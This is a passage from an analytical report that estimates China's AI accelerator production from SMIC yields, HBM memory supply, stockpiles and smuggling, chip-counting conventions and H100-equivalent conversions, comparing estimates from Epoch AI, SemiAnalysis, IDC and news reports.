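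Some of these numbers come from secondhand reports. TechNode took Mizuho's estimate from another website, and Zafar worked from a snippet of the Morgan Stanley report posted on social media. Zafar's article also gives the bank's forecast of SMIC's 2027 AI chip revenue as 136 million yuan. Investing.com later reported the bank's previous 2027 forecast as 136 billion, and only billions make sense for chips that cost 50,000 yuan or more each.

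Converting the yield estimates to defect densities makes them comparable. The table treats each yield as that of a 665 mm² die and uses the Poisson formula to calculate the corresponding yields for other dies. The 18% in the top row follows from Epoch AI's phone-chip assumption.

| Yield on a 665 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Yield on a 137 mm² phone chip | 910Cs per wafer | 950s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
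| 18% | 0.26 | 70% | 7 | 25 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 72% | 8 | 27 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 78% | 12 | 35 |
| 70% | 0.05 | 93% | 28 | 58 |

The 2025 yield estimates of 18% and 30% are closer than they look, because they imply phone-chip yields only eight percentage points apart and numbers of 950s per wafer that differ by 40%. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 is a much stronger claim, since SMIC would have to cut its defects by 70% in about two years to reach it. Each wafer would then supply four times as many 910Cs as it does at an 18% yield, and Chinese AI chip output could rise very fast without any growth in wafer capacity.

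The Financial Times figure is of little use without a die size, so it can't go in the table. If it meant that SMIC got 30% on phone processors while TSMC got 90%, only 0.3% of 665 mm² dies would work, and SMIC could hardly make Ascends at all. If it meant that SMIC got 20% on a large die while TSMC got 60%, it would agree with CSIS. The second reading fits what SMIC has since produced.

It is also unclear what counts as a working die. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that chip designers almost always build in redundancy, so a defect usually disables one component and leaves the rest running. Nvidia disables faulty components by blowing tiny electrical fuses on the chip. Most 910B and 910C chips ship with some compute elements switched off, according to the Tom's Hardware article on Huawei's TSMC dies. Counting only perfect dies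 would therefore understate how many Huawei can sell, while counting every sellable die may include many that run below full speed. None of the reports on the bank estimates specify which definition the analysts used.

### Production time and dating errors

SMIC takes about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished 7 nm dies, and packaging and module assembly take two more, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by 3DTested. The article compares this with 90 to 100 days at TSMC, which covers only the wafer. Advanced packaging adds 30 to 60 days, so the full process takes four to five months at TSMC, compared with about eight at SMIC.

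The longer time at SMIC probably has more than one cause. Export controls bar SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns in a single exposure. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines need several exposures for each fine pattern (multi-patterning), which adds steps. But TSMC's original 7 nm process also relied on DUV and, according to the article, did not take nearly as long. SMIC may also have too few of the better machines or run its fabs less efficiently.

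A slow fab can still have high output once its line is full, but it has many more wafers in progress at any moment. At 45,000 starts a month, a six-month process keeps 270,000 unfinished wafers in the fab, about twice as many as at TSMC's pace. Engineers also wait longer to find out whether a change has improved yield, which slows learning.

Multiplying monthly wafer capacity by twelve can assign chips to the wrong year. SemiAnalysis's figure of 80,000 wafers a month for 2027 gives 960,000 wafers. But if the SemiAnalysis figures are year-end rates and capacity grows evenly between them, the accelerators that SMIC's customers finish in 2027 come from roughly 690,000 wafers, started between about May 2026 and April 2027. Multiplying by twelve therefore gives a total nearly 40% too high, and the error grows with the speed of expansion. Epoch AI found that treating year-end capacity properly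 and allowing five months for production cut one of its estimates for Huawei by a factor of four. That estimate used Chinese memory wafers, whose number was growing about sixfold in a year.

Forecasts that count dies cause a similar confusion. JP Morgan expected Chinese fabs to make 800,000 to 850,000 large dies for Huawei in 2026, but it counted them at the wafer stage, so some will not reach customers as accelerators until 2027. An analyst who compared the forecast with 2026 shipments would find a shortfall even if the forecast were exactly right. Because of the same delay, if SMIC lost access to an essential material in January, accelerators already in production would keep arriving until about August.

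### What a teardown can show

The strongest public evidence about Chinese manufacturing comes from laboratories that buy chips and take them apart. Technicians remove the packaging, photograph the die and examine cross-sections under electron microscopes. They can measure the die's area, which is used to calculate dies per wafer, and the spacing and density of its circuits. They can often identify the fab as well, as they did with the TSMC dies in the 910C.

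Several laboratories have examined the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) confirmed that SMIC had produced it with DUV machines alone. James's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, in its own teardown, measured a spacing of 32.5 nm between the finest metal lines. This is tighter than on 18A, Intel's most advanced process, but the transistor density was 38% lower than 18A's. Shilov's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026) put N+3's density on a par with that of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, and its performance and efficiency behind those of modern nodes. Epoch AI estimates 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

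These measurements help explain how much computing SMIC can fit on a given area of silicon. They can't show yield, because every chip sold has already passed its maker's tests, and a Kirin from a line that yields 30% looks the same under the microscope as one from a line that yields 90%. A teardown also can't show how many wafers SMIC started or what each chip cost to make, and finding TSMC dies in one 910C does not establish how many others contain them.

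In March 2026, TechInsights concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data centre AI chips. The teardown had established only that SMIC could make a phone processor, so this conclusion rested on what TechInsights knew about DUV, the newness of the process and the effect of die size. In May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) was more hopeful, suggesting that smaller dies with advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields and large volumes. The Poisson arithmetic supports both judgements, giving yields of 12% at 800 mm² and 35% at 400 mm².

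By then Huawei had already chosen the smaller dies. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950PR, a version of the 950 that does not need high-bandwidth memory, was in mass production on N+3 in the first quarter of 2026, with two dies of about 400 mm² each. TechInsights' March conclusion can hold at most for larger dies, or if commercial viability means only making a profit. It is still uncertain how many 950s SMIC gets from a wafer. Each wafer supplies 25 chips if the yield on those dies is 35% and 43 if it is 60%, and a teardown of a finished 950 could not show which yield is correct.

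## Why can memory supply matter more than wafer capacity?

SMIC's advanced lines could have supplied several times as many AI chips in 2025 as Huawei made, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) explains part of the gap. Once the memory runs out, any additional logic dies SMIC makes for these chips go into storage.

### How HBM is made

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Dies meant for HBM are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and must meet stricter requirements, so more of them fail the first tests. Machines etch holes through the silicon and fill them with copper, which will carry signals and power between layers. Grinders thin each wafer to about 0.05 millimetres, and a temporary carrier glued to the wafer keeps it from breaking. After the wafer is cut up, bonding machines stack the dies, usually eight or twelve at a time, and join them with tiny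 bumps of solder.

Heat and pressure can crack or warp such thin dies, and one bad joint can ruin a whole stack. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) modelled these losses for ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. They assumed that 35% of its dies for eight-layer HBM3 pass the first tests and 70% of stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If every layer is equally likely to fail, a 70% survival rate over eight layers means that about 96% of layers bond successfully. At that rate, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive.

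A buyer can't add HBM after packaging, the way one can add memory to a desktop computer. The logic die has room for very little memory of its own, so without the stacks it has nowhere to keep a large AI model. The number of accelerators that a supply of HBM allows is therefore:

accelerators = (stacks available ÷ stacks per accelerator) × packaging yield

The formula includes packaging yield because the memory in a failed package is usually lost. For chips that need eight stacks each, eight million stacks are enough for a million packages, but only 800,000 working accelerators if 80% of the packages survive. Some of that memory may be recoverable. Wang and colleagues report that companies can take HBM off partly assembled modules imported into China and put it on Chinese chips.

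### How far Huawei's stockpile could stretch

Most of the HBM in Huawei's recent chips came from South Korea before American export controls took effect. The United States announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. The American government and press had been discussing the rule for months, so it was expected. According to Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, and 11.4 million in all. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

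Epoch AI used this total to estimate how many more Ascend 910Cs Huawei could build from 2026 onwards. It assumed that each stack holds 16 GB, Huawei got 80% of the stacks, and 80% of packages work. It subtracted from Huawei's share the memory used in the 300,000 older 910Bs (64 GB each) and 610,000 910Cs (128 GB each) that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025.

| Step | Calculation | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
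| Stacks bought before the controls | | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 13.0 million × 0.8 | 10.4 million |
| In working 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 | 1.2 million |
| In working 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 | 4.9 million |
| Used, including failed packages | 6.08 million ÷ 0.8 | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 10.4 million − 7.6 million | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would fill 350,000 packages of eight stacks, and 80% of those gives 280,000 working 910Cs.

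This result is the small difference between two large numbers, so modest changes to the inputs move it a lot.

| Assumption changed | 910Cs the stockpile could still support |
|---|---|
| None | 280,000 |
| Huawei got 70% of the stacks | 150,000 |
| Huawei got 90% of the stacks | 410,000 |
| 75% of packages work | 215,000 |
| 85% of packages work | 345,000 |

The 80% share is probably the weakest input, because nobody outside the trade knows how the buyers divided the stacks. The estimate also depends on how many chips Huawei had already made. Patel and colleagues put its shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all of those chips had drawn on the same 13 million stacks, and all the 2024 chips had been 910Bs, Epoch AI's method would leave enough for only about 60,000 more 910Cs. That is close to Patel and colleagues' September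 2025 forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. Epoch AI leaves out chips from earlier in 2024, which is reasonable if Huawei built them with memory it bought before the rush.

Huawei also can't use the leftover stacks in the Ascend 950DT, its newer chip that uses HBM. Epoch AI explains that the stacks, which are mostly the older HBM2E, don't fit. The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 has four stacks of 24 GB each and needs faster memory. By capacity alone, the remaining stock would appear to support about 370,000 950DTs, but in practice it can only go into more 910Cs.

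### Why SemiAnalysis expected memory to run short

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues concluded that memory, not SMIC, would limit Huawei's output. SMIC was expanding, and Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. They estimated that with enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year instead of 805,000.

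They expected the shortage to be much worse in 2026, when Huawei would have to rely on Chinese memory. They forecast that CXMT would make about two million HBM stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so two million stacks fill 250,000 packages, and even the bottom of the range requires every package to work. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI uses, the same stacks would make 200,000 chips.

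Patel and colleagues contrasted their forecast of about 300,000 chips with the more than five million 910Cs that Huawei could make in 2026 if it had enough HBM to use all of China's advanced logic capacity. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the shortage, because SMIC could make dies for about five million only if it used all its advanced capacity for them and made no phone processors. But memory is still the tighter limit under a far more cautious assumption, since even Morgan Stanley's low estimate of SMIC's AI wafers in 2025 implies dies for about twice as many 910Cs a year as CXMT's memory would support.

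China's requests in trade talks with the United States were further evidence that memory was a constraint. Patel and colleagues noted that Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM but not for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. A government may ask for what it thinks it can get, so the request does not prove that memory was the tightest constraint, but it is hard to explain if China had plenty of HBM.

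Later price increases also suggest that memory supply is limiting AI chip production. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) added that Cambricon's latest sales had missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

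### How much HBM comes from CXMT's wafers

CXMT's total output is a poor guide to its HBM output, for much the same reason that SMIC's total capacity is a poor guide to its AI die output. Wang and colleagues estimate how many of CXMT's wafers go to HBM.

| End of year | CXMT's DRAM wafers a month | Of which HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
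| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT's total capacity grows by a third in 2026, while its HBM capacity grows sixfold. An analyst who projected its HBM capacity from its total capacity would have far overestimated it in 2025 and would then greatly underestimate its growth.

Revenue is an even worse guide. In *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, Chen (2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times that of a year earlier, and that the company took 9% of the world's DRAM revenue. Yet the article still lists HBM among the products in which CXMT lags. Much of the growth came from higher prices. Wang and colleagues found that in the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped 11% more bits of memory, while its average price rose by about 57%.

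High prices for ordinary memory also give CXMT a reason to avoid HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many usable bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM and earns a much higher margin. Ordinary DRAM made up about 99% of the company's 2025 revenue, and the prospectus for its planned 29.5 billion yuan stock market listing did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues doubted that profit alone would persuade CXMT to move so many wafers to HBM, so they built government pressure into their forecast. If Beijing pushed harder, HBM output could rise quickly without new fabs. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's capacity.

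The dies-per-wafer formula helps show what 30,000 wafers a month can supply. If a memory die covers 120 mm², a wafer holds about 528 dies, enough for 66 eight-layer stacks. At a 25% overall yield, about 16 of those stacks work. A wafer of Ascend 950 logic dies supplies 25 chips, which need 100 stacks if all of them are 950DTs, so each logic wafer would need about six of CXMT's memory wafers. At the 70% yield that Reuters' sources attribute to SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, it would need a little over two.

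The same numbers come close to Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese-made HBM could equip 240,000 950DTs in 2026. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would process 360,000 HBM wafers in a year. Dividing by four, as Epoch AI does to correct for year-end capacity and production time, leaves about 90,000 wafers, or roughly 1.4 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of these and adds the output of XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, which it puts at a tenth of CXMT's. That makes about 1.2 million stacks, enough for 245,000 chips with four stacks each at 80% packaging yield.

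The agreement shows that the estimate is internally consistent, but several of its inputs are assumptions. Epoch AI did not measure XMC's output, and Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM could fall faster than expected, because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production of their own AI chips. Epoch AI also assumes that the 2026 chips are a 96 GB version with eight-layer stacks. The 144 GB version also has four stacks, but they probably have twelve layers each, so the same supply of memory dies would equip only 160,000 chips, and fewer after the extra losses from taller stacks.

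HBM output is useful for estimating China's AI chip production because Chinese designers cannot legally buy advanced HBM abroad. It would be a poor guide to South Korea's AI compute. SK Hynix and Samsung took 83% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Reuters. But Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia alone uses 52% of the world's supply in 2026, so much of South Korea's output ends up in data centres that American companies own.

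### What happens when a chip does without HBM

Patel and colleagues (2025) judged slower memory, such as the LPDDR used in phones, unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei nevertheless uses slower memory in a chip with a narrower purpose. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, Xu (2025) announced two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic die and different memory. The 950PR, which has the slower memory, is for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage when a language model reads the user's prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decode, when the model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time.

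Huawei calls the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, a low-cost type of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR. Its main evidence is that the memory has half the bandwidth of the 910C's and, in a purported photograph of the chip, sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT was also making plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM when the 950PR entered mass production in early 2026. Epoch AI does not rule out that CXMT designed a custom hybrid for Huawei. Either way, an analyst who counted only standard HBM stacks would have missed the 950PR, which Epoch AI expects to make up half of Huawei's 2026 output.

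Memory bandwidth matters most during decode, because the chip must reread the model's weights (its learned numbers) for each new token. The table shows the maximum speed for one user if the model takes up 100 GB and the chip reads all of it for each token.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read 100 GB | Maximum tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 31 ms | 32 |
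| Ascend 950PR, as announced | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 63 ms | 16 |
| Atlas 350, the first card with a 950PR | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s | 71 ms | 14 |
| Ascend 950DT, as announced | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 25 ms | 40 |

The Atlas 350 figures come from Tom's Hardware and are lower than those Huawei announced. Actual speeds differ from these speeds because real systems serve many users with each read of the weights, and many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. Even so, a chip with half the memory bandwidth has half the maximum speed. During prefill, the chip processes many tokens for each read of the weights, so its arithmetic speed is usually the limit and slower memory has little effect.

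Huawei's chip count can therefore rise while memory bandwidth per chip falls. The 750,000 950PRs that Epoch AI expects for 2026 have the same total memory bandwidth as 375,000 910Cs. They are more useful than 375,000 910Cs for prefill, and a company that runs both versions can use the better-suited one for each stage of the work.

Using slower memory also lets the same number of DRAM wafers equip more chips. If the 950PR's memory is ordinary DRAM, as Epoch AI infers, and ordinary DRAM wafers hold three times as many bits as HBM wafers, then the wafer area needed for the memory in one 96 GB 950DT would be enough for more than two 950PRs. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's published plans to 2029 that later chips will use slower memory, but notes that a bad enough shortage could change those plans. Even Nvidia, which has the world's largest allocation of HBM, is reducing the amount of memory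 in its flagship chip for 2027.

### Memory from sources no one has named

Some HBM reaches China illegally, and estimates of the amount are little more than informed guesses. Epoch AI based its estimate on the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that analysts suspect of supplying restricted HBM to China. It counted revenue above their normal level as HBM sales, converted it to memory at $15 per GB and assigned 80% of the result to Huawei. It estimated that Huawei used this memory in 910Cs in 2025, which left enough stockpiled HBM for another 150,000 of the chips and raised the number Huawei could build in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

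At 80% packaging yield, 150,000 910Cs need 24 million GB, which implies about 30 million GB smuggled in all, or around $450 million of unexplained revenue at $15 per GB. This estimate depends heavily on the price, and Reuters' sources say that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. If the price in 2025 averaged $30 per GB, the same revenue would have bought half as much memory, and the total for 2026 would fall to 355,000.

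The method also misses any route that does not pass through those two companies. Patel and colleagues believed that the CoAsia and Faraday trade had stopped by September 2025, after they exposed it, but they expected that other routes existed. Wang and colleagues described some in June 2026, including sales through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries. In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information, an American technology news site, that Huawei had told some customers to find their own HBM. Memory that customers buy would not appear in Huawei's purchases, but accelerators built with it would still add to China's compute.

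Huawei's own memory is even harder to trace. The company has announced the capacity and bandwidth of HiZQ 2.0, the HBM for the 950DT, but Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei had not disclosed how it makes or packages its in-house HBM. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, reported in late November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source.

An estimate based on known HBM suppliers will therefore be too low if Huawei has an unidentified supplier. It will be too high if packaging capacity or logic dies run out first, which is why Epoch AI says its HBM-based projections may be better read as upper limits on what Huawei can make from domestic parts.

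### Chinese HBM production in late 2026

The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a more advanced generation than HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production (trial runs before a process is fully proven) and suggested that mass production could follow in 2027.

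Reuters gave more detail on 28 October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, and it was likely to cost more than foreign equivalents. Samsung was already selling HBM4, so CXMT was at least one generation behind.

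The reported yield is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues modelled in June for HBM3, which should be easier to make. They expected a lower yield for HBM3E, at least with twelve layers. CXMT may have improved faster than they expected, or Reuters' sources may define yield differently, for example by excluding dies that fail before stacking.

Market data show almost no Chinese HBM. Counterpoint put shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron, the American memory maker. These add up to 101% because of rounding, so CXMT's share was too small to register, although it took 10% of all DRAM revenue that quarter. Downing wrote in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet.

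Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM is hard to reconcile with this reporting. Those chips need about 1.2 million working stacks. Even if CXMT had processed all 30,000 HBM wafers a month in both November and December, it would have made under a million stacks at the yield above, and most would not have reached finished accelerators until 2027.

The estimate could still be right if CXMT and XMC made enough HBM3 earlier in the year, since Reuters' account of limited production concerns only HBM3E. But Wang and colleagues wrote in June that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-layer HBM3, which suggests that some existed but probably not over a million stacks. A journalist might also reasonably not describe CXMT's modelled output of 1.4 million stacks as production "in volume", since it is about a tenth of what China bought before the controls.

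The 2026 estimate therefore looks too high, perhaps by most of the 240,000 chips. If none of them arrived this year, Huawei's output would be 16% below Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million, and many would probably appear in 2027 instead. A teardown of a 950DT could show who made its memory, as teardowns of the 910C did.

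## What does a count of AI chips leave out?

A count of finished accelerators is a much better guide to AI compute than a count of wafers or memory stacks. It already reflects losses in the fab, in stacking and in packaging, and it doesn't require guessing how many of SMIC's wafers went into phones. The most widely quoted count for China comes from IDC, an American market research firm. Reuters reported its 2025 figures, which appear in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

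| Vendor | Accelerators shipped in China, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% |
| Other Chinese vendors | about 340,000 | 9% |

IDC's figure for Huawei is within 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000, although the two may rest partly on the same sources. IDC's count also reflects changes in the AI chip market that the national output figure doesn't show. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000, according to the IDC data in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). China's output of integrated circuits rose 23.1% over the same six months.

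A count of AI chips leaves out how much they differ in speed. Nvidia's B300, the later version of its Blackwell chip, does arithmetic about 17 times as fast as the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules, yet each adds one to the count. Vendors and reporters also disagree about what counts as one chip.

### Dies, packages and cards

IEEE ComSoc's blog post *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarizes a September 2025 Bloomberg report on Huawei's production plans for 2026. It lists about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range. These figures are compatible because each 910C uses two logic dies, so 600,000 of them use 1.2 million and leave up to 400,000 for other models. At the full 1.6 million dies, the plan came to between 800,000 and 1 million finished chips, depending on whether the other models use two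 dies or one.

Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. That figure is close to the 1.6 million dies that Huawei reportedly planned at most, but it counts packaged chips with two dies each. Epoch AI's estimate therefore requires three million working dies, nearly twice Huawei's reported maximum.

The same confusion affects accounts of the silicon Huawei obtained from TSMC. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted 2.9 million dies. The Wire China, a news magazine, describes a report in which Nvidia told the American government that Huawei had stockpiled two to three million AI chips made by TSMC. These are probably the same pieces of silicon, in which case they are enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

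Nvidia has changed how it counts chips more than once. Its Blackwell rack, the NVL72, holds 72 packages with two dies each. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that the next generation, Rubin, would go into a rack called the NVL144. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap* explains that Rubin also has two dies per package and that Nvidia had begun counting dies instead of packages. In 2026 the company went back to counting packages, and James's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the Rubin rack as an NVL72 with 72 chips. An analyst who estimated Rubin output by multiplying the number of racks by the number in the rack's name would have halved the estimate when the name changed.

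In late 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and six million Blackwells, excluding China. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the methods paper for Epoch AI's sales data, points out that small print on his slide defined each Blackwell package as two chips. Nvidia had therefore shipped three million Blackwell packages, fewer than its Hopper total. But the figure of six million, which counts each die as a chip, is the better guide to computing power here. A B200, the standard Blackwell, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so three million of them equal about 6.8 million H100s.

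Even a chip's model name can be ambiguous. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had moved the name "B300" to a single-die version of the chip, half the size of the original, and planned to mount two of these packages on one module. A count of 16 B300s could then mean 16 single-die packages on eight modules, or 16 full-size chips with twice the silicon. IDC's figures are ambiguous in a similar but milder way, because the Reuters story gives the Chinese total in cards and Huawei's share in chips. A card usually carries one package, but some carry two.

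### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents (H100e) with this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's dense FP8 speed ÷ 1,979)

The H100's dense speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. Dividing one chip's dense speed by another's doubled speed would make the result wrong by a factor of two.

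The H20 shows how much the conversion matters. You and colleagues estimate that it brought in about 13% of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products between February 2024 and April 2025. Thirteen per cent of the $102.3 billion for the year to January 2025 is $13.3 billion, and Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion of H20s in the next quarter. At roughly $12,000 each, the total of about $18 billion bought 1.5 million chips. The H20's dense FP8 speed is 296 TFLOP/s, or 15% of the H100's, so those chips equal about 220,000 H100e. At $25,000 each, the average price that Huang's figures imply for Hopper chips, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s. An estimate of China's new compute that treated Nvidia's sales there as H100 sales would therefore have been about three times too high.

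Huawei's output shrinks less when converted to H100 equivalents (H100e). You et al. estimate that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025, worth 70,000 and 460,000 H100e respectively. The total is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000, or an average of 0.66 H100e per chip. Some of the uncertainty comes from the published speeds for versions of the 910B, which range from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s in the 16-bit format.

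Unit counts can also understate or overstate growth in compute. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the compute they provided doubled because Google had moved to a faster model, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI expects Huawei's unit output to rise 88% in 2026 but its compute only 66%, because the new Ascend 950 provides about 0.5 H100e, compared with roughly 0.76 for the 910C. The Wire China cites an Epoch AI estimate that Huawei made 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or half that share when adjusted for power.

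### China's market by card and by compute

IDC's shares cannot be converted directly to H100 equivalents (H100e) because the published figures do not break down Nvidia's 2.2 million cards by model. The table below shows four possible breakdowns. It counts each Huawei chip as 0.66 H100e and assumes that other Chinese accelerators match the 910B, at 0.35. It omits AMD for simplicity, so its shares by card differ slightly from IDC's.

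| Make-up of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards | Nvidia's H100e | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share | Other Chinese vendors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share by card, for comparison | n/a | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| All H20s | 330,000 | 28% | 46% | 25% |
| Three-quarters H20s, one-quarter H100s | 800,000 | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| Half H20s, half H100s | 1,270,000 | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| All H100s | 2,200,000 | 73% | 18% | 10% |

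If every Nvidia card was an H20, Huawei supplied more compute than Nvidia with little more than a third as many chips. If every Nvidia card was an H100, Nvidia supplied four times as much compute as Huawei. If a quarter of Nvidia's cards were H100s and the rest were H20s, the H100s provided more than two-thirds of Nvidia's compute.

The cards were probably not all H20s. By April 2025, when the American government stopped H20 exports, Nvidia had sold only about 1.5 million, most of them in 2024. The government agreed in July to license the H20 again, but IDC's two reports imply that Nvidia shipped about a million cards in China in the second half of the year. Some may have been H20s that server makers had in stock. Others may have been cheaper cards for running small models, which would lower Nvidia's share of compute, or smuggled H100s and Blackwells, which would raise it a lot.

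The 2026 figures have the same gap. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives shares by card for the first half of the year, which suggest that Huawei had almost caught up. But IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34%, or whether it had included the B200 and B300. Nvidia's 678,000 cards would provide about 100,000 H100 equivalents if they were all H20s, at most a third of Huawei's compute, but 1.7 million if they were all B300s, at least four times Huawei's.

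*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese vendors had taken more than half of their home market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. This may be because Chinese vendors sold many weak chips and Nvidia sold fewer, stronger ones, though Nvidia's better software would also contribute.

### What the number formats change

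H100-equivalents depend on the number format a chip uses for its arithmetic. A 16-bit floating-point number (FP16) can take at most 65,536 different values, an FP8 number at most 256 and an FP4 number only 16. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip typically doubles its speed each time the number of bits halves. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 GB in FP16, 100 GB in FP8 and 50 GB in FP4.

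Number formats with fewer bits produce larger rounding errors. Training makes a very large number of tiny corrections to a model's weights, and a coarse format can round them away, so developers have usually trained in FP16 or a similar format, and more recently partly in FP8. A finished model can often run acceptably in FP4, especially if its developers prepared it for that. FP16 and FP8 speeds are therefore better guides to training capacity, while FP4 speed matters mainly for inference (running finished models).

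The speed gap between two chips can change with the number format. In FP4, the B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOP/s (thousands of TFLOP/s) and the Ascend 950 reaches 2, so the B300 is 6.75 times as fast. The B300's FP16 speed is about 2.5 PFLOP/s. If its FP8 speed is twice its FP16 speed, as on the H100, it is about five times as fast as the 950 in FP8. Nvidia designed the B300 to be unusually fast in FP4, so a comparison in that format favours it.

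The number format can reverse the ranking of Huawei's chips. The 910C has no native FP8 mode, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 speed by the H100's FP16 speed of 989 TFLOP/s. This implies an FP8 speed that the 910C does not have. When it has to run an FP8 model in FP16, it reaches about 750 TFLOP/s, while the 950 reaches 1,000. That makes the 950 a third faster, although its H100e score is a third lower. The 910C can do eight-bit arithmetic on whole numbers, which is enough for some inference. For developers who need FP8, though, Huawei's move to the 950 adds more useful compute than the H100e total suggests.

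### Arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth?

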